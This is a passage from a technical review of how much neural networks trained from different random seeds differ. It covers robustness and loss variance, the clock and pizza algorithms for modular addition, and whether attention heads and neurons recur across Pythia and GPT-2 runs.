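This conclusion doesn't extend to every property of a network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) repeated the split-half test on certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small perturbation changes the network's answer. Ten networks trained on handwritten digits had an accuracy spread of 0.057 points but a robustness spread of up to 28.9 points. Their robustness scores on the two halves were at least 96% correlated, so the seeds really did differ in robustness. On photographs of Martian frost, the correlation was as low as 31%, but each half contained only 50 images. The contrast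 with accuracy is somewhat exaggerated, because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a chosen test accuracy.

In language models, most of the small spread in loss between seeds seems to come from real differences between the models. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a model with 50 million weights from five seeds. The standard deviation of the validation loss was 0.0027, while they estimated the uncertainty from the finite validation set at only 0.00063. This is compatible with Jordan's result, because the validation set here had 204,800 text sequences, which leaves so little test noise that even tiny differences between models become visible.

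Benchmark scores vary more between runs than perplexity does. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was fixed, although perplexity stayed fairly stable. The spread alone can't show how much of this is chance in which questions each run answers correctly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives stronger evidence of real differences, because its fine-tuned models varied between seeds by about twice the sampling error expected from 1,000 questions. That sampling error tends to overstate the chance variation between runs, since it also includes variation from which questions are on the test.

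### Does the spread shrink in larger models?

Three comparisons across model sizes give different answers, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Measure of the spread | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* | 95% interval for validation loss | ±0.0053 | ±0.0011 |
| Jordan | real standard deviation of accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.21 points | 2.08 points |
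| *The FID Lottery* | training speed-up from the luckiest seed | 1.25× | 2.0× |

*BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) trained BERT models on molecules, with five seeds per size. The interval for the loss across seeds was about five times narrower for the largest model than for the smallest. But the loss itself fell by 71%, so as a share of the loss, the interval narrowed only from 1.1% to 0.8%.

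Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and the larger model was far less consistent across runs. This may be due more to the training recipe than to size, since earlier work suggests that a gradual warm-up and longer training with smaller steps can reduce the instability.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) studied image generators and compared seeds by how many training steps they needed. In the largest model, the best seed needed 1 million steps to reach the score that the worst seed reached after 2 million. But progress slows late in training, so a small gap in score can correspond to a large gap in steps. These figures therefore don't establish that scores vary more between seeds in larger models.

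Training settings also affect how much runs differ at a fixed size. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs of a language model with 111 million weights had very similar losses, except when the learning rate stayed constant at its highest setting and the training loss sometimes spiked. Ajroldi and colleagues found up to three times as much variation between seeds with higher learning rates or smaller batches. The inverse relation with width was found in random-feature models, and nobody has established a similar rule for large language models. Large language models also train on much of their text only once and don't fit it exactly, so it isn't clear where their interpolation threshold would be.

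### Similar predictions from unrelated features

Even where the spread in predictions shrinks, the networks needn't have matching features. In a random-feature model, each seed draws its own hidden units, so unit 12 in one run has no counterpart in the next. Two very wide models still make nearly the same predictions, because each sums over many random units. Their overall geometry would match too, with a CKA close to 1, but a finding about any single unit would not replicate. The theory can't predict which features two trained networks will share, because it leaves out how networks learn features.

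Ensembling shows even more clearly that predictions can become more consistent without representations becoming more similar. The average output of ten runs varies less from one set of seeds to another than the output of a single run does, but averaging doesn't change the networks themselves. Wider networks did have more similar representations in the toy experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, but finding this required comparing the representations directly.

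## Do networks that learn the same small task find the same algorithm?

Researchers have compared separately trained networks most closely on modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and must output (a + b) mod n, the remainder when the sum is divided by n. Days of the week work this way with n = 7. If Sunday is 0, then four days after Friday is 5 + 4 = 9, which has remainder 2 when divided by 7, so the day is Tuesday. There are only n² possible inputs, and a formula with a few terms describes most of what each neuron computes, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether two networks that master the task have learned the same algorithm.

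### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do it. The networks turn addition into rotation around a circle. A frequency k sets how far apart neighboring numbers lie on the circle. With ω = 2πk/n, the algorithm is:

1. Place a at the point (cos ωa, sin ωa) and b at (cos ωb, sin ωb).
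2. Add the two angles with the identities cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb and sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.
3. For every possible answer c, take the dot product of the result with (cos ωc, sin ωc). This gives the logit cos ω(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each number is 51.4° from the next. The points for 5 and 4 are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives −0.22 × −0.90 − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine and 0.97 for the sine, which is the point for 2. The logit for 2 is therefore 1, and the next highest logits are 0.62, for 1 and 3.

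A single frequency works less well as n grows because neighboring answers lie closer together. With n = 113, which Nanda and colleagues used, the correct logit would exceed the next best by only 0.0015. Networks therefore add the logits from several frequencies.

### Why many sets of frequencies work

There are three different frequencies modulo 7, because k and 7 − k give mirror images of the same circle. The table shows the logits for 5 + 4 with every possible choice.

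| Frequencies | Correct answer (2) | 1 and 3 | 0 and 4 | 5 and 6 | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | 1.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| all three | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

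All three pairs are exactly tied. If we rename every number x as 2x mod 7, sums remain correct, but frequency 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, and 3 becomes 1. Renaming a pair this way doesn't change how well it can perform, so an objective that covers all 49 questions has the same value for all three. Modulo 59, there are 29 frequencies and 118,755 ways to choose five of them, which fall into 4,095 families of 29 exactly tied sets.

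Sets from different families can differ in quality, but most are good enough. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved this for m frequencies drawn at random. With probability at least ρ, the correct logit leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

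For a modulus of n = 59, five random frequencies give a lead of more than 0.5 at least 90% of the time, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

One exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which receives each number as a separate on–off input. It uses all the available frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer makes it use only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

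### How frequencies spread over neurons

A theory from 2026 explains where the seed comes in. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on every question modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, so its input has the form cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ), where the phase φ varies from neuron to neuron. In the theory, the neuron then squares this sum, which supplies the multiplication that step 2 needs:

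[cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)]² = [1 + cos ω(a − b)] × [1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)]

The neuron's outgoing weight for answer c is proportional to cos(ωc + 2φ), with exactly twice the incoming phase. One neuron alone gives a noisy answer, because φ still affects the result. But the phases of neurons that share a frequency spread evenly around the circle, and averaging over them leaves

½ [1 + cos ω(a − b)] × cos ω(a + b − c)

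The sum over all 11 frequencies has its highest peak at the correct answer and two peaks half as high at c = 2a and c = 2b. He and colleagues call this sum a flawed indicator of the correct answer.

Within each neuron the frequencies compete, much as features did in the three-layer model, and the one with the best combination of initial strength and phase alignment wins. A follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves that with random initial weights a neuron is equally likely to settle on any frequency. If 512 neurons settle independently on 11 possible frequencies, the chance that any frequency goes unused is below 10⁻²⁰. In practice, every seed then produces the same set of frequencies, although a given neuron will usually have a different frequency in the next run. With 20 neurons, one or two frequencies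 would typically be missing, and which ones would depend on the seed.

Weight decay can make the set smaller even in a wide network. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show that a neuron survives only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough to outpace the decay. Whether this happens depends on the neuron's initial weights. In their experiments, most neurons shrank toward zero, and the few that grew had nearly pure frequencies.

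The same analysis explains why the features are sines and cosines. For a fixed a, the correct answer is b shifted by a, and all such shifts share the same eigenvectors, which are made up of sines and cosines. Each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others while the weights are small. So a run learns sines and cosines because of the data, but which frequencies it keeps depends on its initial weights.

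### One family of algorithms for many groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used such groups to test whether networks learn the same features and circuits.

One proposed algorithm works for any finite group. It assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, but this report calls it a "matrix representation" to avoid confusion with a network's activations. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and for each candidate c computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices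 are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2 cos ω(a + b − c), so each frequency ω corresponds to one matrix representation.

In the main S₅ network, two matrix representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One, called "sign", records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, called "standard", uses 4-by-4 matrices. Deleting everything except these two from the logits did not hurt performance. Deleting the standard part raised the loss from almost zero to 7.23, which is worse than guessing.

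Across 50 seeds, most networks used two matrix representations, typically the same two, but some used others or learned more than two. Simplicity didn't fully predict which ones they learned. Many runs learned five-dimensional representations when smaller ones would have been enough, and runs learned the standard representation more often than an equally large alternative that performs better for the same total size of the weights. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general algorithm across seven groups and two architectures, and concluded that the evidence favors weak universality over strong universality.

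### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks don't even share the algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with normal attention and others with constant attention, which adds the two embeddings. The rotation algorithm, which they call the clock, has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, something normal attention can do but constant attention can't.

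For the second version they described a different procedure, the pizza. It starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(ω(a − b)/2) × (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line whose angle is half that of the sum. The network then has to double the angle, which it can do with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A ReLU layer can compute absolute values easily. They also remove a possible error, since the first factor may be negative and put the midpoint on the opposite side of the center. The two algorithms give different logits:

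clock: cos ω(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos ω(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the pizza unreliable when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the center. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. At frequency 1, the clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases, while the pizza gives it 0.90 for the first sum and only 0.22 for the second. At frequency 2, the pizza's logits are 0.62 and 0.90, so a second frequency can compensate where the first is weak.

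Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the constant-attention network. When they kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%. The constant-attention network answered 33% of questions correctly with one circle and 91% with three. The network with attention needed three circles to answer all of them correctly.

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify many networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct logit among questions with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all questions. A network that uses the pizza algorithm should have high symmetricity and low irrelevance. The constant-attention network scored 99% and 0.17, and the one with normal attention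 scored 33% and 0.85. When they gradually increased the share of normal attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The algorithm therefore depended largely on the architecture, but some networks near the boundary may combine the two.

Those plots leave out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and 6 to 12% of deeper ones, passed the test for circular embeddings. Others had embeddings on a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues didn't analyze further. But the test may be too strict, because it is applied to one principal component at a time, and two frequencies of equal strength can blend within a component even if each forms a perfect circle.

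### Cosets and an abstract algorithm

The algorithm for general groups has also been disputed. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained to combine permutations under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues. According to McCracken and colleagues, the study found circuits based on cosets and no sign that matrix multiplication was universal. Cosets divide a group into equal-sized, non-overlapping parts. In S₅, for example, the 24 permutations that move the fifth object to second place form a coset.

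Cosets are enough to find the answer without multiplying matrices. If b moves the fifth object to second place, and a moves whatever is in second place to fourth, then b followed by a moves the fifth object to fourth place. That leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one.

The two accounts are harder to separate than they seem, because a neuron that responds to exactly one of these cosets is, apart from a constant, built entirely from entries of the standard matrix representation. Chughtai and colleagues' finding of that representation in the weights is therefore compatible with either account. The accounts differ in how they explain the way the network combines a and b, which was also the least complete part of the matrix explanation.

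McCracken and colleagues built on the coset result to argue that clocks, pizzas and permutation circuits follow a single template. For modular addition, the template resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, under which the remainders of a number modulo 7 and 13 determine that number modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with remainders of 3 and 10. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset, so the answer is the only number in both cosets.

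A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together when a frequency arranges them on a circle. Each neuron responds to one such set, and sets from several frequencies overlap at the correct answer. In their account, networks differ in how they compute which numbers belong to these sets but share the overall procedure.

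The evidence comes from fitting sine waves to neurons in many networks with different depths, architectures and training settings. In fully connected networks, replacing the neurons with their fitted sine waves often left accuracy at 100%. In later layers of transformers, the fits also needed terms in a + b. With n = 66, which has exact cosets, networks more often learned the frequencies that produce them.

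However, the template is broad, so fitting it is not a demanding test. McCracken and colleagues note that any neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the main empirical finding is that neurons follow sine waves. They also haven't tested the groups between modular addition and permutations, so universality across all groups is still a conjecture.

### Do clocks and pizzas have the same geometry?

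In December 2025 largely the same group returned to the clock and the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at all first-layer neurons with the same frequency together, before the ReLU. Their activations across the n² questions form a cloud of points, which could have one of three shapes:

clock circle: (cos ω(a + b), sin ω(a + b))

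pizza disc: (cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb)

torus: (cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb, sin ωb)

The torus, the surface of a ring, keeps a and b separate. Adding its first coordinate to its third and its second to its fourth gives the disc, so the disc is a flattened torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if each neuron computes cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ′), the cloud is a disc when φ = φ′ in every neuron and a torus when the two phases vary independently. A circle can't occur under these assumptions, so whether clocks exist depends on whether neurons in trained networks have this form.

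They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found discs in both. In each network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance in the frequency they examined. According to their appendix, they then trained 703 networks of each of four types: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, fully connected networks that add the embeddings, and fully connected networks that place them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded which inputs a and b activated it most, which reveals its phases. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy between the resulting distributions, a distance that is 0 when they are identical.

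| | Constant attention ("pizza") | Learned attention ("clock") | Embeddings side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings added | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Constant attention | – | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Learned attention | – | – | 0.17 |

The supposed clocks and pizzas are by far the closest pair, although the difference between them is statistically significant. An analysis of the holes in the point clouds, with 100 seeds for each depth from one to three layers, gave the same grouping. The first layer mostly formed a disc in three of the architectures and a torus in the one that places the embeddings side by side.

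That is strong evidence against two unrelated geometries, but the networks are not identical. On Zhong and colleagues' gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart, compared with 1.35 between constant attention and side-by-side embeddings. Some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention networks also had a component that depends on a + b, as a clock requires. Attention appears to perform some of the multiplication, though much less than in the clock account.

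The disc also fits the theory of He and colleagues, in which each neuron has the same phase for a and b. The averaged output contains the factor ½[1 + cos ω(a − b)], which equals cos²(ω(a − b)/2), the square of the pizza's extra factor. A network that adds the two inputs before its only nonlinearity can hardly avoid a dependence of this kind on a − b.

### Steering the solution with the learning rule

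The learning rule, like the architecture and the seed, can affect the solution. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, compared runs that had the same data and initial weights but computed or applied their updates differently. Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing the training examples to answering new ones. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the questions.

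The effective number of neurons, (sum of aⱼ)² / (sum of aⱼ²), measures how many neurons contribute to the solution, where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. It is 256 if all the aⱼ are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Ordinary training with Adam gave about 154 in the first layer. Sager and colleagues then rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same length, without changing its direction, before passing it to Adam. The effective number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In both cases, a trigonometric formula fitted to the network's training logits gave the correct answer for every held-out question, so the algorithm appears to be the same.

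Weight decay causes the difference. A neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large enough relative to the decay, and equal gradients keep all neurons above that level. Rescaling only the decay for each neuron had the same effect. The equal-gradient rule also worked on a network that had already generalized, spreading the solution over nearly the whole layer within a few hundred passes through the data.

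The effective number varied little between seeds, so a seed sweep under Adam would make it look as if the task itself requires about 154 neurons. Weight decay produced the same kind of misleading agreement in the two-weight model. The size of a pruned circuit may also depend on how the network was trained, not just on the task. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, greedy pruning to 95% accuracy kept 33 to 98 neurons after ordinary training and 138 to 229 after training with equal gradients.

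None of the rules that generalized produced the pizza pattern. This may be due more to the architecture than to the rules, since these networks read a and b through separate weights, much like the networks with side-by-side embeddings that formed a torus. With some rules, the networks never learned the algorithm. For example, networks trained with sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, fit every training example but stayed near zero accuracy on new questions.

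### What counts as the same solution?

Similarity scores can be low even when two networks use the same algorithm. If two runs use the same number of frequencies, all with equal strength, then the correlation between their logits, and the mean CCA and linear CKA of their ideal final embeddings, all equal the fraction of frequencies they share. For example, two networks working modulo 7, one with frequencies 1 and 2 and the other with 1 and 3, would score 0.5, although renaming the numbers turns one network into the other. Two runs that each picked five of 29 frequencies at random would score 0.17 on average.

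Real networks seem to behave somewhat like this. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, the logits of two Adam runs had a correlation of only 0.446. Those networks needed about seven of their 15 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, and two random sets of seven would share a fraction of 0.47 on average. The closeness of these two numbers may be partly coincidence, because the trigonometric pattern explained only 57% of the variance in the networks' logits. Logits from networks trained with different learning rules had correlations of 0.427 to 0.467, so changing the rule altered the outputs about as much as changing the seed.

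Whether a second run has found the same solution therefore depends on what one compares.

| What one compares | Does a second seed match? |
|---|---|
| A particular neuron | Usually not, because its frequency and phase depend on the initial weights |
| The set of frequencies | Yes if the network learns all of them, usually not if it keeps a handful |
| The geometry of one frequency | Mostly, if the architecture is the same |
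| The abstract algorithm | Apparently, though the networks with non-circular embeddings are an open question |

The broader descriptions hold across more runs but predict less about any one of them. "It adds up logits from a few frequencies" is true of every row in the table for 5 + 4, but it doesn't determine which wrong answers have logits closest to Tuesday's. Those answers are Monday and Wednesday with frequencies 1 and 2, Sunday and Thursday with 1 and 3, and Friday and Saturday with 2 and 3. The three networks have the same loss and accuracy, but if noise disturbed their logits, they would tend to make different mistakes, and predicting those mistakes would require knowing each network's frequencies.

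## Which parts of a language model recur when it is trained again?

Researchers can check each modular addition run against the known possible solutions, whereas for language they have no such list and compare runs with each other, at levels from whole answers to single neurons. Coarse properties seem to recur more reliably than fine ones, although much depends on how each study defines a match.

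### Answers and linguistic information

The Pythia seed sweep is the main source for such comparisons, because its models are public at 154 points during training. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. For a given size, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across the ten seeds. Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

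kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 until the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5. If the models choose each of a test's four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so two runs with a kappa of 0.5 give the same answer on 62.5% of the questions. A finished run agreed about as much with its own checkpoint from step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, as with another finished run.

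Runs can also agree closely because none of them has learned much yet. Kappa peaked at 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to give non-random answers, and the researchers suspect that all the runs had started from the same wrong default answer. The early convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues observed in next-token predictions also occurred while the predictions mostly reflected token frequency, and it ended when the predictions began to depend on context.

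After training, runs with different seeds still disagree more about some words than others. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five seeds at each model size on 4,662 tokens of text. The runs agreed most when the next word was frequent or a function word, such as "the" or "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and least on rare words. On rare words, the runs differed more after training than before it. This can happen because untrained models all give every token nearly the same probability. Two runs can therefore make similar predictions about grammar but quite different ones about content.

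Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations for seven linguistic tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. Probe scores followed similar trajectories in every seed, starting to rise around step 1,000 and mostly leveling off by step 10,000. They conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. But they fitted a new probe to each run, so equal scores imply only that a probe can recover the information in every run. The information could lie in different directions or layers. They compared probe directions only between successive checkpoints, not between seeds.

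Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the model with 410 million weights, were outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. The researchers summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The outliers skipped a state and later returned to earlier ones, and they left the usual sequence long before their scores dropped. Even so, predicting a run's final accuracy this way required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method can't yet identify a bad run early.

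A researcher who used only seed 3 would be describing an atypical model. The outliers can also affect studies that compare seeds, particularly when they include only a few. For example, the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used include seed 3.

### The same schedule in different places

A previous-token head is an attention head that mostly attends to the token just before the current one. Such heads are useful in many circuits, including induction circuits, where they work with a later head to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. He scored each head by the average share of attention from a token to the one before it, and followed the highest score in each run.

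At every model size, this score rose sharply between about steps 512 and 2,000. The curves of two seeds at the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. This is partly because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Even curves from models of different sizes had a correlation of 0.95. The seeds also share a learning-rate schedule, which reaches its maximum around the time the score rises. Fehlauer and colleagues name the warm-up in this schedule as a possible source of artifacts in their early phases, and it might also help to synchronize the heads.

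The location of the heads was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Trott therefore argues that researchers should specify whether a claim about a circuit is meant to generalize in function, timing, position or some other respect.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for heads that help distinguish the senses of a word. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" (food) or "friendly" (animal). The head that attended most to the settling word was in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia-14M seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In both groups, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

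The two studies may have found some of the same heads. In the sentences used to compare seeds, the cue always comes immediately before the ambiguous word, so an ordinary previous-token head would score highly. Rivière and Trott tested this in the main Pythia-14M model by inserting extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two candidate heads in layer 3 still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mostly to "of". The split between layers 3 and 4 in the two studies may therefore be the same finding.

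They also tested whether the candidate heads matter for disambiguation, which they measured by how well distances between a word's representations in different sentences matched human judgments of relatedness. They set the heads' query and key weights to zero, which removes any preference for particular tokens. This lowered the score more than doing the same to other heads in layer 3, by about a fifth of the model's original score. They ran this test only on the main model, so it is unknown whether the layer 4 heads in the other seeds have the same effect. In Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads, removing the six best candidates had a far smaller effect, possibly because other heads perform the same function.

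Models trained from different seeds can share an organization even when different heads fill the same roles. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights from four seeds and measured the susceptibility of each head to each token. Roughly, susceptibility measures how the loss on one token changes when small changes to a head's weights raise the overall loss. It is negative if the loss on that token rises by more than the average, which means the head supports the prediction, and positive if the loss rises by less or falls, which means the head works against the prediction.

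The model has 16 heads, so every token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues used UMAP, a method designed to keep similar lists close together, to draw these lists as points on a flat map. Reordering the heads doesn't change the distances between the lists, so two runs can produce the same map even if different heads do a given job. Their four runs used different heads for induction, but word endings, numbers, repeated sequences and other kinds of token appeared in similar parts of all four maps.

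However, much of this similarity may be easy to achieve. A single axis accounts for 95% of the variation at the end of training, and it mostly separates tokens that nearly all the heads support from tokens that nearly all of them oppose. If this axis depends mainly on the data, any reasonably trained model would have it. The second axis accounts for little of the variation but is more informative, because it picks out the heads of the induction circuit in all four seeds. Wang and colleagues compare the maps themselves by eye, and they caution that UMAP can distort large distances.

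### Matching attention heads one by one

Bali and colleagues made the largest comparison of individual heads. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models. Twenty-four of these had two, four or eight layers, and each of them had 50 runs. The other two were versions of GPT-2 Small with 12 layers and five runs each. Their score starts from a head's attention pattern, a table that lists how much attention each token in a text gives to itself and to every earlier token. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these patterns, so they can be compared directly across seeds. For one head in a reference run, the procedure is:

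1. Feed the same prompt to a second run. Take the cosine similarity between the head's attention table and the table of each head in the same layer of the second run, treating each table as a long list of numbers.
2. Repeat this for 100 prompts and average the similarity for each pair of heads.
3. Keep the highest average. This is the best match in the second run.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for all the other runs and average the best matches.

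The result is the head's stability, and a layer's stability is the average over its heads. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Across the models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was roughly 40 to 80% of the way through the network. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly. For most heads, the best match was still at a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighboring layers.

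The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Some widening is expected because the extremes are picked from more layers. The 12-layer models were also trained on different data, and more of it, than the others.

Several heads in the reference run can have the same best match in the second run, which may leave another head there without a counterpart. The score also doesn't measure what a head writes to the residual stream, so two heads that attend to the same tokens can match even if they move different information.

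### What would unrelated heads score?

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what heads with different functions would get, and Bali and colleagues don't report such a baseline. It can't be zero in general, because attention is never negative and every token's attention adds up to 1. The cosine similarity is easy to calculate for some idealized heads:

| Pair of heads | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
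|---|---|---|---|
| All attention on the previous token; all on the first token | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All attention on the previous token; attention spread evenly | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 60% on the first token and 40% on the previous one; 60% on the first and 40% on the current one | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The last row is the worrying one, because heads in trained language models often put much of their attention on the first token when they have little to contribute. This pattern doesn't reveal their function, yet two heads that share only this pattern can score as high as the average in layer 5. Picking the best of eight candidates raises the expected score further.

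The dip in stability in the middle layers could partly reflect how much the heads within each layer resemble each other. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single run and found that those in early and late layers are more alike than those in the middle layers. When all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them will provide a good match, so stability may be higher in the early and late layers partly because matches are easier to find there. Separating this effect from a real difference in stability would require subtracting a baseline for each layer.

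The baseline also matters when interpreting the effect of prompt length. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But in the table, the similarity between heads with fixed, different functions also falls with length, so some of the drop is a property of the score.

Weight decay had the most practical effect. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues therefore trained every model with both plain Adam and AdamW, which adds a form of weight decay. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, but only slightly in the shallower models with feed-forward layers. It hardly changed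 perplexity.

One explanation is that weight decay narrows the choice between near-degenerate solutions, as it did in the two-weight model. Another is that weight decay shrinks the query weights, which tends to flatten attention patterns, and flat patterns resemble each other even when the heads do different things. The reported scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Heads that fail to recur would matter less if the model could do without them. To test whether it can, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero and measured the rise in perplexity. They report that unstable heads become relatively more important in deeper layers. But the evidence is thin. They describe the correlations between stability and importance within layers as small and somewhat noisy, and a layer with eight heads would need a correlation of about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at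 the usual 5% level.

They also found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. This makes sense because the stream receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, and two runs can divide the same sum among their heads in different ways, just as the linear networks divided the same product among their layers. But they measured the stream's stability with CKA and the heads' stability with cosine similarity between attention tables. These measures have different chance levels, so a higher score for the stream doesn't by itself establish that it recurs more reliably.

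### Few neurons have a close match

The best-known study of neurons does subtract a baseline. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, using the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. For each neuron in one run, they recorded its activations on 100 million tokens and searched each of the other runs for the neuron with the highest correlation. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which approximates a rotation. If individual neurons had no special status, the mixtures would match just as well. The difference is the excess correlation:

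excess correlation = average best match with a neuron − average best match with a random mixture

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5. Just over 1% of neurons met this threshold in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) and in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 Small than to GPT-2 Medium.

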